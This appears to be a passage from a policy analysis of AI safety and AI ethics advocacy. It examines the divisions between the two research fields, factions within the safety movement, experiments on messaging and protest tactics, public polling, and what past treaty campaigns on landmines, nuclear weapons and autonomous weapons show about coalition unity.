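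Their figures on distance are more persuasive. Chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. They connected 23.6 per cent of pairs within safety but only 15.0 per cent within ethics. Ethics researchers were therefore slightly less likely to be connected to one another than to safety researchers, so ethics looks more like a scattered field than a closed one.

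Even a perfect map of co-authorship would be weak evidence about advocacy. People usually write papers with colleagues who share their methods. An expert on neural networks and a scholar of employment discrimination could support the same treaty without having a reason to write a paper together. Campaigners, lobbyists and union officials seldom publish at machine learning conferences, so the map would leave most of them out. It could also make opponents look united, since a safety researcher at an AI company may have written several papers with someone who wants that company to stop.

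### What researchers write about each other's field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured the division by the content of papers instead of by co-authorship. They collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and used a language model to score how seriously each engaged with the other field. They checked 272 papers themselves. Only 163 papers engaged with the other field's positions or tried to integrate its concerns. Of these, 72 discussed both sets of concerns without connecting them, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's outlook. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to make such attacks.

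Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the other 95.4 per cent "disengagement", which they define as deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. They infer too much from silence, because an engineer who has found a way to make image recognition more reliable usually has no reason to mention the dispute. It is more informative that fewer than one paper in a hundred was openly hostile. Arguments on social media may be more hostile, but the study did not cover them.

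The two fields also overlap on the subject closest to a treaty, since both have published work that treats weak global coordination as a risk. In papers that engaged with the other field, researchers writing about competition between developers largely agreed that racing undermines safety. They disagreed mainly over whether anyone could make cooperation between companies and states credible and enforceable. Evidence on verification could narrow that disagreement, because it is about feasibility.

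Neither study tells us much about the AI safety movement, because most "safety" papers are about something else. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 of them and found that only 28 (1.3 per cent) dealt with catastrophic risk. Safety abstracts tended to describe what a model does, such as producing a forbidden answer, rather than who is harmed. None named Black communities. The documented harms to them in hiring, health care and speech recognition mostly appear in ethics papers, under the heading of bias. An ethics campaigner could reasonably conclude that "safety" excludes the people they represent, but a campaigner against superintelligence would also find little about their concerns in these papers.

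### Building superintelligence carefully or not at all

The sharpest disagreement over binding rules is within the safety community. Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides the community into people who want to build superintelligence and people who oppose racing to it. In his account, the first camp usually blames the race on capitalism, missing regulation or China, and wants its own company or country to win. The second camp opposes the race because of the risk of extinction, loss of control or tyranny.

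The size of each camp is hard to measure. Tegmark uses the 2025 statement against superintelligence as a dividing line, but people had many reasons for not signing it. An employee of a leading AI company told Tegmark they would have signed but feared for their career. Tegmark then offered to hold such signatures back until an agreed number of colleagues had also signed. An OpenAI researcher who disagreed with the statement replied that signing would not harm anyone at the company, though others pointed out that no one could promise the same about future employers. Another person, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, liked the new statement's call for safety but rejected its demand for public support, fearing that a poll or referendum would decide the matter.

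Surveys do not settle the question either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI professionals when they would like artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. The safety researchers, only about ten of them, mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", an answer that members of both of Tegmark's camps could give. *AI 132 part 2 actively making it worse* includes an informal poll on the forum of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that shaped much of AI safety, in which 26 per cent wanted to stop or pause AI globally. Forum poll respondents are not a representative sample, but the result makes it doubtful that a global pause was ever the movement's common position.

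Opponents of racing are divided too. Some would never build superintelligence, while others would wait until someone can show that it is safe. In the replies to Tegmark, supporters of a moratorium treated this as a question for later and described PauseAI and Stop AI as on the same team for now. Postponing the question works well for a campaign, since both groups want the same first step. It would be harder in treaty negotiations, because the treaty would probably have to specify whether, and on what conditions, states could lift the ban.

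Tegmark also doubts that politicians have noticed the split. He thinks most people, including senior decision-makers, ask only whether someone wants to speed AI up or slow it down. If he is right, contradictory advice from the two camps cannot have put many politicians off. The split could still do harm, because a minister who hears a company's safety team ask for voluntary commitments may think that this is all the safety community wants. The divisions have since become easier to see. In September 2026, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) gave American public radio listeners a guide to the factions, and described a range of competing voices instead of two sides.

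### Whether to work with AI companies

The dispute over AI companies became more public in November 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic supported the Paris Call alongside Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. Nine days later, ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, the Center for AI Safety signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" against the company. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The Center had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, which Anthropic's chief executive signed.

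Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has complained that effective altruists "want Anthropic to win the race". Some of them prefer a relatively careful developer to a careless one, and think that if the careful one stopped alone, a rival would take its place. That worry is not an argument against a treaty that binds every developer at once, but it makes people reluctant to join a campaign against the company they trust most.

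A contributor to *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* identifies what may be the main source of disagreement over when to pause. Someone who expects AI to turn out well, given sensible precautions, will want governments to be able to pause it later but will see a pause today as a terrible waste. Someone who thinks governments may no longer be able to stop AI by then will want to stop now. Both could support building the systems needed for a pause, including the data centre monitoring that a treaty would require, but they can cooperate on this only if nobody makes support for an immediate pause a condition of joining.

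Some people already think this way. One PauseAI member who replied to Tegmark imagined an Anthropic employee who had the same fears but weighed the options differently, and wanted to cooperate with that person rather than belong to a separate group.

### An attempt to coordinate American groups

The director of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, tried to get American safety organisations to work together. "Orphaned Policies", a post in the director's series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, lists eleven proposals that nobody had turned into a detailed plan or taken to politicians, including compulsory insurance for AI developers and an international crisis hotline. When a reader from the French group CeSIA complained that everyone was pushing their own idea, the director replied that efforts to coordinate American advocates had been somewhat helpful. But the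 groups had different funders, principles and interests, and telling each other about their work did not lead them to unite behind a single task.

This is one person's experience, but that person made the attempt, and the three obstacles are believable. A group that depends on a donor cannot easily adopt a demand the donor dislikes. A group that opposes all work on superintelligence will not campaign for a licence to build it. Organisations also need successes of their own to show their supporters, so they have a reason to keep their own version of a proposal. More meetings would not remove any of these obstacles, but a funder could remove the first by paying for joint work.

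The series also describes a shortage of advocates. The director estimated that the United States had about 200 full-time researchers on AI governance and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. An orphaned proposal may therefore lack people to promote it even if no one in the movement opposes it. The director blames funders, saying they know too little about politics and choose grants too informally. Major funders had refused to support the Center, which gives the director a motive to criticize them, but the staffing estimate does not depend on that criticism.

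Secrecy makes coordination harder still, because groups that hide their main concern from politicians are also hard for possible allies to find. The director did not publish the list of organisations behind the estimate, partly because some groups that work on catastrophic risk present themselves as general think tanks. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the summer of 2026, the head of CeSIA writes that almost all the think tanks whose staff talked freely about existential risk in private obscured it in public.

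### Counting organisations and demands

The CeSIA essay estimates that the whole field of AI safety governance has about 45 organisations and 500 people. The Climate Action Network alone has more than 2,500 member organisations. Forty-five groups should find it easier to agree on a demand than 2,500 would, so the field's small size does not explain its lack of coordination. Size is another possible explanation for its weak influence, though, because even a united field of 500 people would have trouble reaching the governments of nearly 200 countries.

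CeSIA also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. An exact search misses people who express the same fear in other words, and about 7 per cent of submissions raised loss of control in some form. More than 200 called for red lines, far more than mentioned superintelligence, which suggests that a shared demand can attract people with very different worries. The count does not show whether they would draw the lines in the same places.

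The head of CeSIA argues in an essay that industry lobbyists have an easier task because they all want less regulation, whereas safety advocates make many different demands. This contrast is overstated, since the same essay notes that company chiefs have asked for international standards. The essay concludes from the contrast that safety groups should be willing to give up their own variants and ask for the same thing, even if it is not the best option. CeSIA itself found this difficult and declined to co-sign a joint submission by about ten organisations because the submission named no specific risk.

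A better test of fragmentation would trace which groups share donors, sign the same letters and lobby for the same bills. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left money and lobbying out of their study, although they suspect these may be the main causes of the most hostile exchanges. They also note that scholars have only partly mapped the safety community and have done little comparable work on the ethics community.

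## Experiments and surveys on messages, tactics and public support

If talk of extinction makes people care less about discrimination or surveillance, ethics campaigners have a good reason to keep away from the safety movement. Bristow and colleagues thought that data could settle whether it does, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich have since collected data on it.

### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

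Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts differed in content but not in tone.

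The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table compares ratings of present harms between people who saw these headlines and the control group. The adjusted P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

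| Rating of present harms | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
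| Impact if they occurred | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The rating rose slightly in the third experiment, which was partly a replication. The simple average of the two changes is a fall of about 0.15 points. The third experiment's unadjusted P values also imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of its ten-point ratings is unlikely. A large distraction effect on individual readers therefore looks improbable, though a very small one is possible.

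Participants also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. People already find the ethics campaigners' case more convincing, and extinction warnings do not seem to change that.

But the questionnaire asked everyone about present harms, which reminded them that those harms exist. Outside an experiment, a story about extinction may push a story about a wrongful arrest off the front page, and readers cannot rate a story they never see. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. The charge that the two communities compete for public sympathy is therefore weak. They could still compete for grants and ministers' time, which experiments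 with headlines cannot test.

### What makes people act

*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal by Social Change Lab on Manifund, observes that majorities tell pollsters they are concerned about AI but few join a campaign. The group called this the "mobilization gap" and proposed to test which harms would move people from worry to action.

In a randomised trial in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and researchers measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, summarises the results. Environmental damage scored 100 on the index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated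 intention, although signing takes little effort. The index appears to give the most mobilising harm a score of 100 and to score the others relative to it. If so, the 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act on extinction, and the absolute differences between harms could be much smaller than the differences between their scores.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking in an earlier test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Among 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children mobilised them most and messages about existential risk least. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential change, and do not see themselves in stories about everyone dying. The last two obstacles might be easier to overcome than the first. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, an experiment led by Tabi Ward,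 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about risks ranging from biased facial recognition to the design of chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did.

The issues that alarm people about AI may also differ from those that move them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported in early 2026 that other work by Social Change Lab had found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the British public see AI as a threat. A person can fear such weapons and still be more willing to sign something about a local data centre.

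These findings favour a broad alliance, but the harms that mobilise people best are local, and concern about them may be hard to turn into lasting support for a treaty. A cap on the capability of AI systems would not protect a town's water supply, and someone who joins over water may leave once the council rejects the data centre. The essay expresses the hope that narrow campaigns will produce testing rules and independent oversight that regulators can later extend to the most advanced systems, but acknowledges that this is the least proven part of its argument.

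One way around the problem is to tell people about both kinds of harm in sequence. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held in July and August. The most persuasive case for safety rules began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the hacking of Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. It worked with men and women, conservatives and liberals. Focus groups have no control group, so Engagious cannot say how much the sequence changed opinions, or whether the last step added anything to the first two. Still, the result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that concern about one kind of harm need not reduce concern about another.

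### Whether confrontational groups help moderate ones

Advocates disagree about tactics, and the public may judge a whole movement by its most disruptive members. These members, whom researchers call the radical flank, may help or hurt moderates.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others that it blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. The researchers separately varied the group's goal, from better conditions on farms to an end to all use of animals. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. The other experiment, with 1,656 people, used climate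 groups. Its radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

In both experiments, support for the peaceful group was higher when the first group had used radical tactics. It averaged 5.25 instead of 5.01 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and 73.2 instead of 69.3 out of 100 in the second. Willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions rose from 48.9 to 53.1. These effects are small, around 0.14 of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the animal rights group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times the peaceful group's gain.

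In these experiments, the radical group's tactics produced this effect, while its goals made almost no difference to the peaceful group's popularity. This casts some doubt on a common argument in AI politics, that a group demanding a total ban makes a licensing law look like a compromise. Radical tactics did not change people's wider attitudes to animal rights, and in the climate experiment they did not lower support for climate policies. A radical flank may therefore help a moderate organisation find supporters without increasing support for the policy, which a treaty depends on.

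A survey about real protests supports the same conclusion. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people around the time of Just Stop Oil's protests on the M25, the motorway that circles London. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group (P = 0.004). Support for climate policies also rose, but the researchers attribute most of that to news coverage of a UN climate summit. The survey had the advantage of asking about real organisations, but people were not randomly assigned to notice the protests, so those who followed the news closely might have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth anyway.

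Other experiments are less encouraging. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, describes two experiments that used invented newspaper articles. In Britain, 485 people read about a campaign over sustainable food at a university, and a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the United States, 455 people read about opposition to fracking, and a radical flank instead reduced support for the radicals. Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments covering movements such as animal rights, opposition to abortion and protest against Donald Trump. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they found that extreme protests made people identify less with the movement and support it less.

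The results are easier to reconcile if the public sometimes sees moderates and radicals as separate groups and sometimes as one movement. Simpson and colleagues presented two organisations with different names, one straight after the other, which they say probably sharpened the contrast. They expect the benefit to moderates to shrink, and perhaps to reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the groups are really one or work closely together.

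Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks this very unlikely for AI safety, because few people outside the field know its organisations and a visible protest will shape how they see all of them. Protest groups and policy institutes may also share donors, and Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch how safety money connects to policy advocacy. This is a political judgement, and Leicht does not measure whether voters confuse the groups. It is plausible, though, especially if Tegmark is right that senior politicians only ask whether someone wants AI to go faster or slower, since they would then see little difference between a think tank and a group of protesters.

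Simpson and colleagues suggest that a moderate group may gain more if it explicitly distances itself from radicals. Transformer reported that both PauseAI and the more confrontational Stop AI condemned violence in late 2025, after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist. A united movement could do worse than a divided one in this respect, because a joint platform with confrontational groups would blur the distinction that helps moderates.

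None of the flank experiments described here concerned AI. The radicals in them threw stones, while AI campaigners have so far relied on milder actions. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) covers the hunger strike outside Anthropic, and *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) recounts the blockade of OpenAI's entrance that led to a jail sentence for a retired teacher. The public may not find these actions radical enough to produce much contrast with moderate groups.

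Social Change Lab's main work on AI protest in 2025 was a study of the movement. *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) criticised most advocacy as "disconnected from broader public energy". Rogers told Transformer that a radical flank could draw attention to everyone's cause or tarnish the whole movement, particularly if it turned violent. Her example of success was Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but made home insulation a prominent issue, after which moderate groups won policy changes. Simpson and colleagues found a different mechanism. Roadblocks can draw attention to a neglected subject, but they may do less for AI, which prime ministers already discuss.

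### What people say they support

Polls find large majorities for regulation, but the questions differ in the trade-offs they present. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) includes a survey of 1,004 likely American voters from 19 and 20 February. More than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI, rejected "fast-and-loose development" and wanted companies to be held accountable for harm. Respondents chose between opposing statements, so the result depends on how attractive the rejected statement is, and few people would choose carelessness. The institute also campaigns for strict limits, so it has an interest in finding high support.

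An October 2025 Gallup poll, cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, is more informative because its question included a trade-off. Eighty per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly as a result. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72 per cent of people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62 per cent in 2023. Neither question mentioned a treaty, and a person could answer yes to both while opposing a pause.

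Two polls in 2025 found majority support for limits on developing superhuman AI. In January, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans". That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent thought that developers should wait to build superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Both sponsors want such limits. The American figure also combines two positions, waiting for proof of safety and never building it, that divide opponents of racing within the movement.

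Felix de Simone of PauseAI says that a pause is "broadly popular" with Americans. He may be right, but politicians can infer little from a policy's popularity about whether it will affect how people vote. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which 22 per cent of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, but 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

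That survey is old, and AI has become much more prominent since. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, concludes that views on AI increasingly affect how people vote. But this prominence may not help the safety movement's main cause. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic Foundation surveys of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which suggest that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Over the same period, data centres became a contentious local issue, and in May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near their community. A candidate could win votes by opposing a data centre without taking any position on superintelligence.

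A more useful poll would ask voters to rank an international limit on AI against the cost of living, health care and immigration, and ask whether they would switch parties over AI limits. Without those answers, a minister can reasonably assume that the 60 or 80 per cent who favour limits will vote on other issues.

### From public opinion to a government's signature

Researchers usually measure attitudes minutes after people have read a message. Most participants in these studies lived in the United States or Britain. Hoes and Gilardi recruited theirs through Prolific, and Simpson and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both services pay people to complete online tasks, and these participants may read a headline more carefully than someone scrolling past it. Social Change Lab warned in its proposal that messages that work in controlled settings might not mobilise anyone outside them.

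Even a lasting change in opinion might not change policy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions over two decades, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did. But it argues that money matters most when an issue is obscure, and that votes count for more once the issue becomes prominent. Leicht gives a supporting example from 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht argues that the senators thought popular opposition to the moratorium was genuine and voted for that reason, and that a visible campaign to manufacture opposition would have made it less convincing.

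In that vote, the senators prevented a change in domestic law and gave up little. To ratify a treaty, they would have to accept lasting limits on an industry they may see as a national advantage. People who back a ban in a poll might also change their minds if they heard that China had refused to sign, and governments have to take that possibility into account from the start.

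## What other treaty campaigns show about unity

Campaigners have won treaties before even though great powers refused to sign, so their record is more relevant to a treaty than polls are. Stix and Maas support their call for a united front with three older episodes. In their view, nanotechnologists lost influence in the early 2000s because they were divided, while geneticists in the 1970s and opponents of missile defence in the 1960s gained it by cooperating. They give each episode a single paragraph, and only the campaign against missile defence ended in a treaty.

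### Nanotechnology, genetic engineering and missile defence

The engineer K. Eric Drexler had predicted machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, and warned that some might copy themselves out of control. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought such machines were impossible, and the two argued in print in December 2003. Stix and Maas think the exchange left people with a caricature of the field, and that researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

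This is weak evidence that division costs influence. The study that Stix and Maas quote blames popular science media for turning uncertain questions into a dispute between two irreconcilable camps. It also says the controversy influenced policy, but that does not mean researchers lost influence. In the same month, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research, so the quarrel had not stopped politicians from supporting the field. Neither Drexler nor Smalley was asking for a treaty. The closest parallel with AI is that they disagreed about whether the feared technology was possible at all.

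The geneticists' example is a better argument for cooperation. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match safety precautions to each experiment's estimated risk and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976.

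Stix and Maas report the view that this openness stimulated public interest and informed the policy debate. Their source is a 1995 retrospective by Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise the conference and so were not neutral. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier. The scientists at Asilomar ran many of the laboratories concerned, so they could carry out much of the agreement themselves. The nearest equivalent in AI is a set of promises by developers, like those that sixteen companies made in Seoul, whereas campaigners for binding rules have to persuade people who do not already agree with them.

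The missile defence case is much closer to what the AI safety movement wants. In the 1950s and 1960s, a network of natural and social scientists opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. They argued that each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Stix and Maas, following a study by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, credit the network's success to its strong agreement on concrete policies, its public ethical arguments, and its contacts with American officials and Soviet scientists. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites.

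The network was united, but some other scientists, including the physicist Edward Teller, supported missile defence, and in 1969 the Senate very narrowly let an American system go ahead. Advocates may not need to unite a whole field if a smaller group has a clear proposal and can reach the right officials. If so, the AI safety movement's insiders may be able to make progress before the ethics and safety communities reconcile.

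The experts' contribution is harder to judge. Both governments had their own reasons to avoid an expensive race to build defences that might not work. Stix and Maas also mention the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Experts supported a deal in both 1946 and 1972, but the two governments both thought one served their interests only in 1972. Experts may have helped to change the governments' minds, but they could not stop the United States from leaving the treaty in 2002, when it wanted missile defences again.

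### Three coalitions against weapons

The modern campaigns most like a movement for an AI treaty are coalitions of non-governmental organisations that oppose particular weapons. The table compares the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) and Stop Killer Robots, which opposes weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

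| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition launched | 1992 | 2007 | 2013 |
| Member groups | More than 1,000 | About 470 by 2017 | 160 in 2020, later more than 180 |
| Main demand | Ban anti-personnel mines | Ban nuclear weapons | Ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control |
| Leading states | Canada, Belgium, Norway, Austria and others | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama |
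| Forum | Separate conference, with voting | UN conference, with voting | UN weapons convention, by consensus |
| Time to a treaty | 5 years | 10 years | No treaty after 13 years |
| Major powers | Britain and France joined; the US, Russia, China and India did not | No nuclear-armed state joined | The US and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty |

The landmine campaign, ICAN and Stop Killer Robots each united behind a single treaty, but only the first two won one, so unity cannot explain the difference. The landmine campaign was the largest and the fastest, but coalitions count their members differently, and ICAN won with far fewer. Stop Killer Robots has also had friendly governments, and four of its seven leading states had sponsored the resolution that launched the nuclear negotiations.

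### How the landmine and nuclear campaigns won

In 1992 landmines were legal, and most armies considered them useful. Campaigners changed that view with data from field hospitals, photographs of people who had lost limbs, and studies disputing landmines' military value. They asked for a total ban, which is easier to explain than rules about which mines an army may lay and where.

Supporters of a landmine ban first tried the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus and can add protocols on particular weapons. A review conference in 1995 and 1996 produced complicated restrictions that treated "smart" mines, which disarm themselves, differently from "dumb" ones. Disappointed governments and campaigners then pursued a ban outside the CCW. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to negotiate one within about a year. Only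 states that publicly supported the goal had full voting rights, and they could settle disagreements by a two-thirds majority. The United States took part and tried to weaken the text, but did not sign. Governments that wanted the ban signed it in Ottawa in December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation.

The landmine campaigners made the same demand of governments but did very different work. Human Rights Watch brought funding and access to decision-makers. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which was not a member of the coalition, joined a public campaign for the first time while continuing its discreet diplomacy. The coalition published lists praising some governments and shaming others, and Diana, Princess of Wales, attracted media coverage. Their example supports the scholars who defend specialised groups as much as it supports Stix and Maas.

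Campaigners against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, took the same route. Only 25 states supported Sweden's declaration on these weapons at the CCW in 2006. Norway invited governments to negotiate outside the CCW anyway, and they adopted a ban in 2008.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) had to change its demand before it could win a treaty. It originally sought a comprehensive convention under which the nuclear-armed states would dismantle their arsenals, but those states had no intention of signing one. It later asked for a ban that other governments could adopt without them. Human Rights Watch's *growing international movement against killer robots* (2017) described this aim as a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, with a focus on their humanitarian impact. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on that impact in 2013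 and 2014. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, then called a negotiating conference, and 122 states voted for the treaty in July 2017.

The successful campaigns therefore had three things in common. A simple prohibition gave many organisations something to agree on and kept the treaty short enough to negotiate quickly. A core group of willing states supplied the diplomats and venues that campaigners lack. Voting prevented an opponent from blocking the text. Unity matters most for the prohibition, because a friendly foreign minister needs to know what to propose, but it cannot replace willing states or voting.

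Leaving the consensus forum also has a drawback, since the states that would have blocked the treaty usually stay outside it. This was tolerable for landmines because production and trade almost stopped, and even some governments that never joined changed their behaviour because the weapon had become stigmatised. But the stigma did not stop Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland from leaving the treaty in the winter of 2025–26, citing the threat from Russia. Finland is now one of the two countries leading the appeal for control of frontier AI, so a government can favour restraint on one dangerous technology while abandoning it on another that it thinks it needs.

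A treaty among willing states has done much less about nuclear weapons. Nine states own all the warheads, and none has given one up under ICAN's treaty. The two coalitions used similar methods, but such a treaty can do far more about a weapon that most armies hold than about one that a few governments control.

### A ban without a united campaign

Governments also banned blinding lasers, which permanently damage soldiers' eyes, under much less outside pressure. Sweden and Switzerland began to seek a ban in 1986, and the Red Cross held four meetings of technical, medical and legal experts between 1989 and 1991. Some non-governmental organisations joined in, but they never coordinated as closely as the landmine or killer-robot campaigners. The Red Cross relied on expertise and private persuasion rather than public shaming.

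In October 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons, before any army had deployed them widely. The United States had first opposed the ban but came to lead the support for it. It also obtained the narrow wording it wanted, which covers weapons designed to blind people permanently but not lasers that do so by accident.

The campaign to ban blinding lasers is some evidence against the view that advocates need a united front. It was more loosely organized than Stop Killer Robots and worked in the same forum under the same consensus rule, yet it succeeded. The most likely reason is that blinding lasers offered armies very little that other weapons did not, so the major powers gave up almost nothing by banning them.

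### Stop Killer Robots after thirteen years

Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013 and, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, demanded a pre-emptive ban. Countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017. By 2020 the coalition had members in 66 countries and had done most of what a campaign can do to educate diplomats.

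Governments had struggled for years to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that included one, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign hoped the CCW's review conference in November would then open treaty negotiations.

Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, as saying that Russia blocked the conference's opening session over the EU's right to speak. Delegates never formally adopted an agenda and met informally all week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that a clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish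 within a year.

The text then weakened quickly. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. That night the majority made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States, and by about two in the morning the draft no longer contained a commitment to a binding result. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the drafters had replaced the first with "elaborate" and deleted the second.

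On Saturday 21 November, the states agreed to give the expert group a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including Russia and the United States. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward". AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described it as a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years, which seems more accurate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

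Two powerful governments did not want a treaty, and the consensus rule let either of them block one. Disagreement among campaigners had very little to do with the outcome. Stop Killer Robots, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Future of Life Institute all condemned it, and Tegmark, speaking for the institute, blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement". Agreement on a definition in September had not been enough to secure a treaty, although Løvold considers the report that the experts adopted that month heavily watered down.

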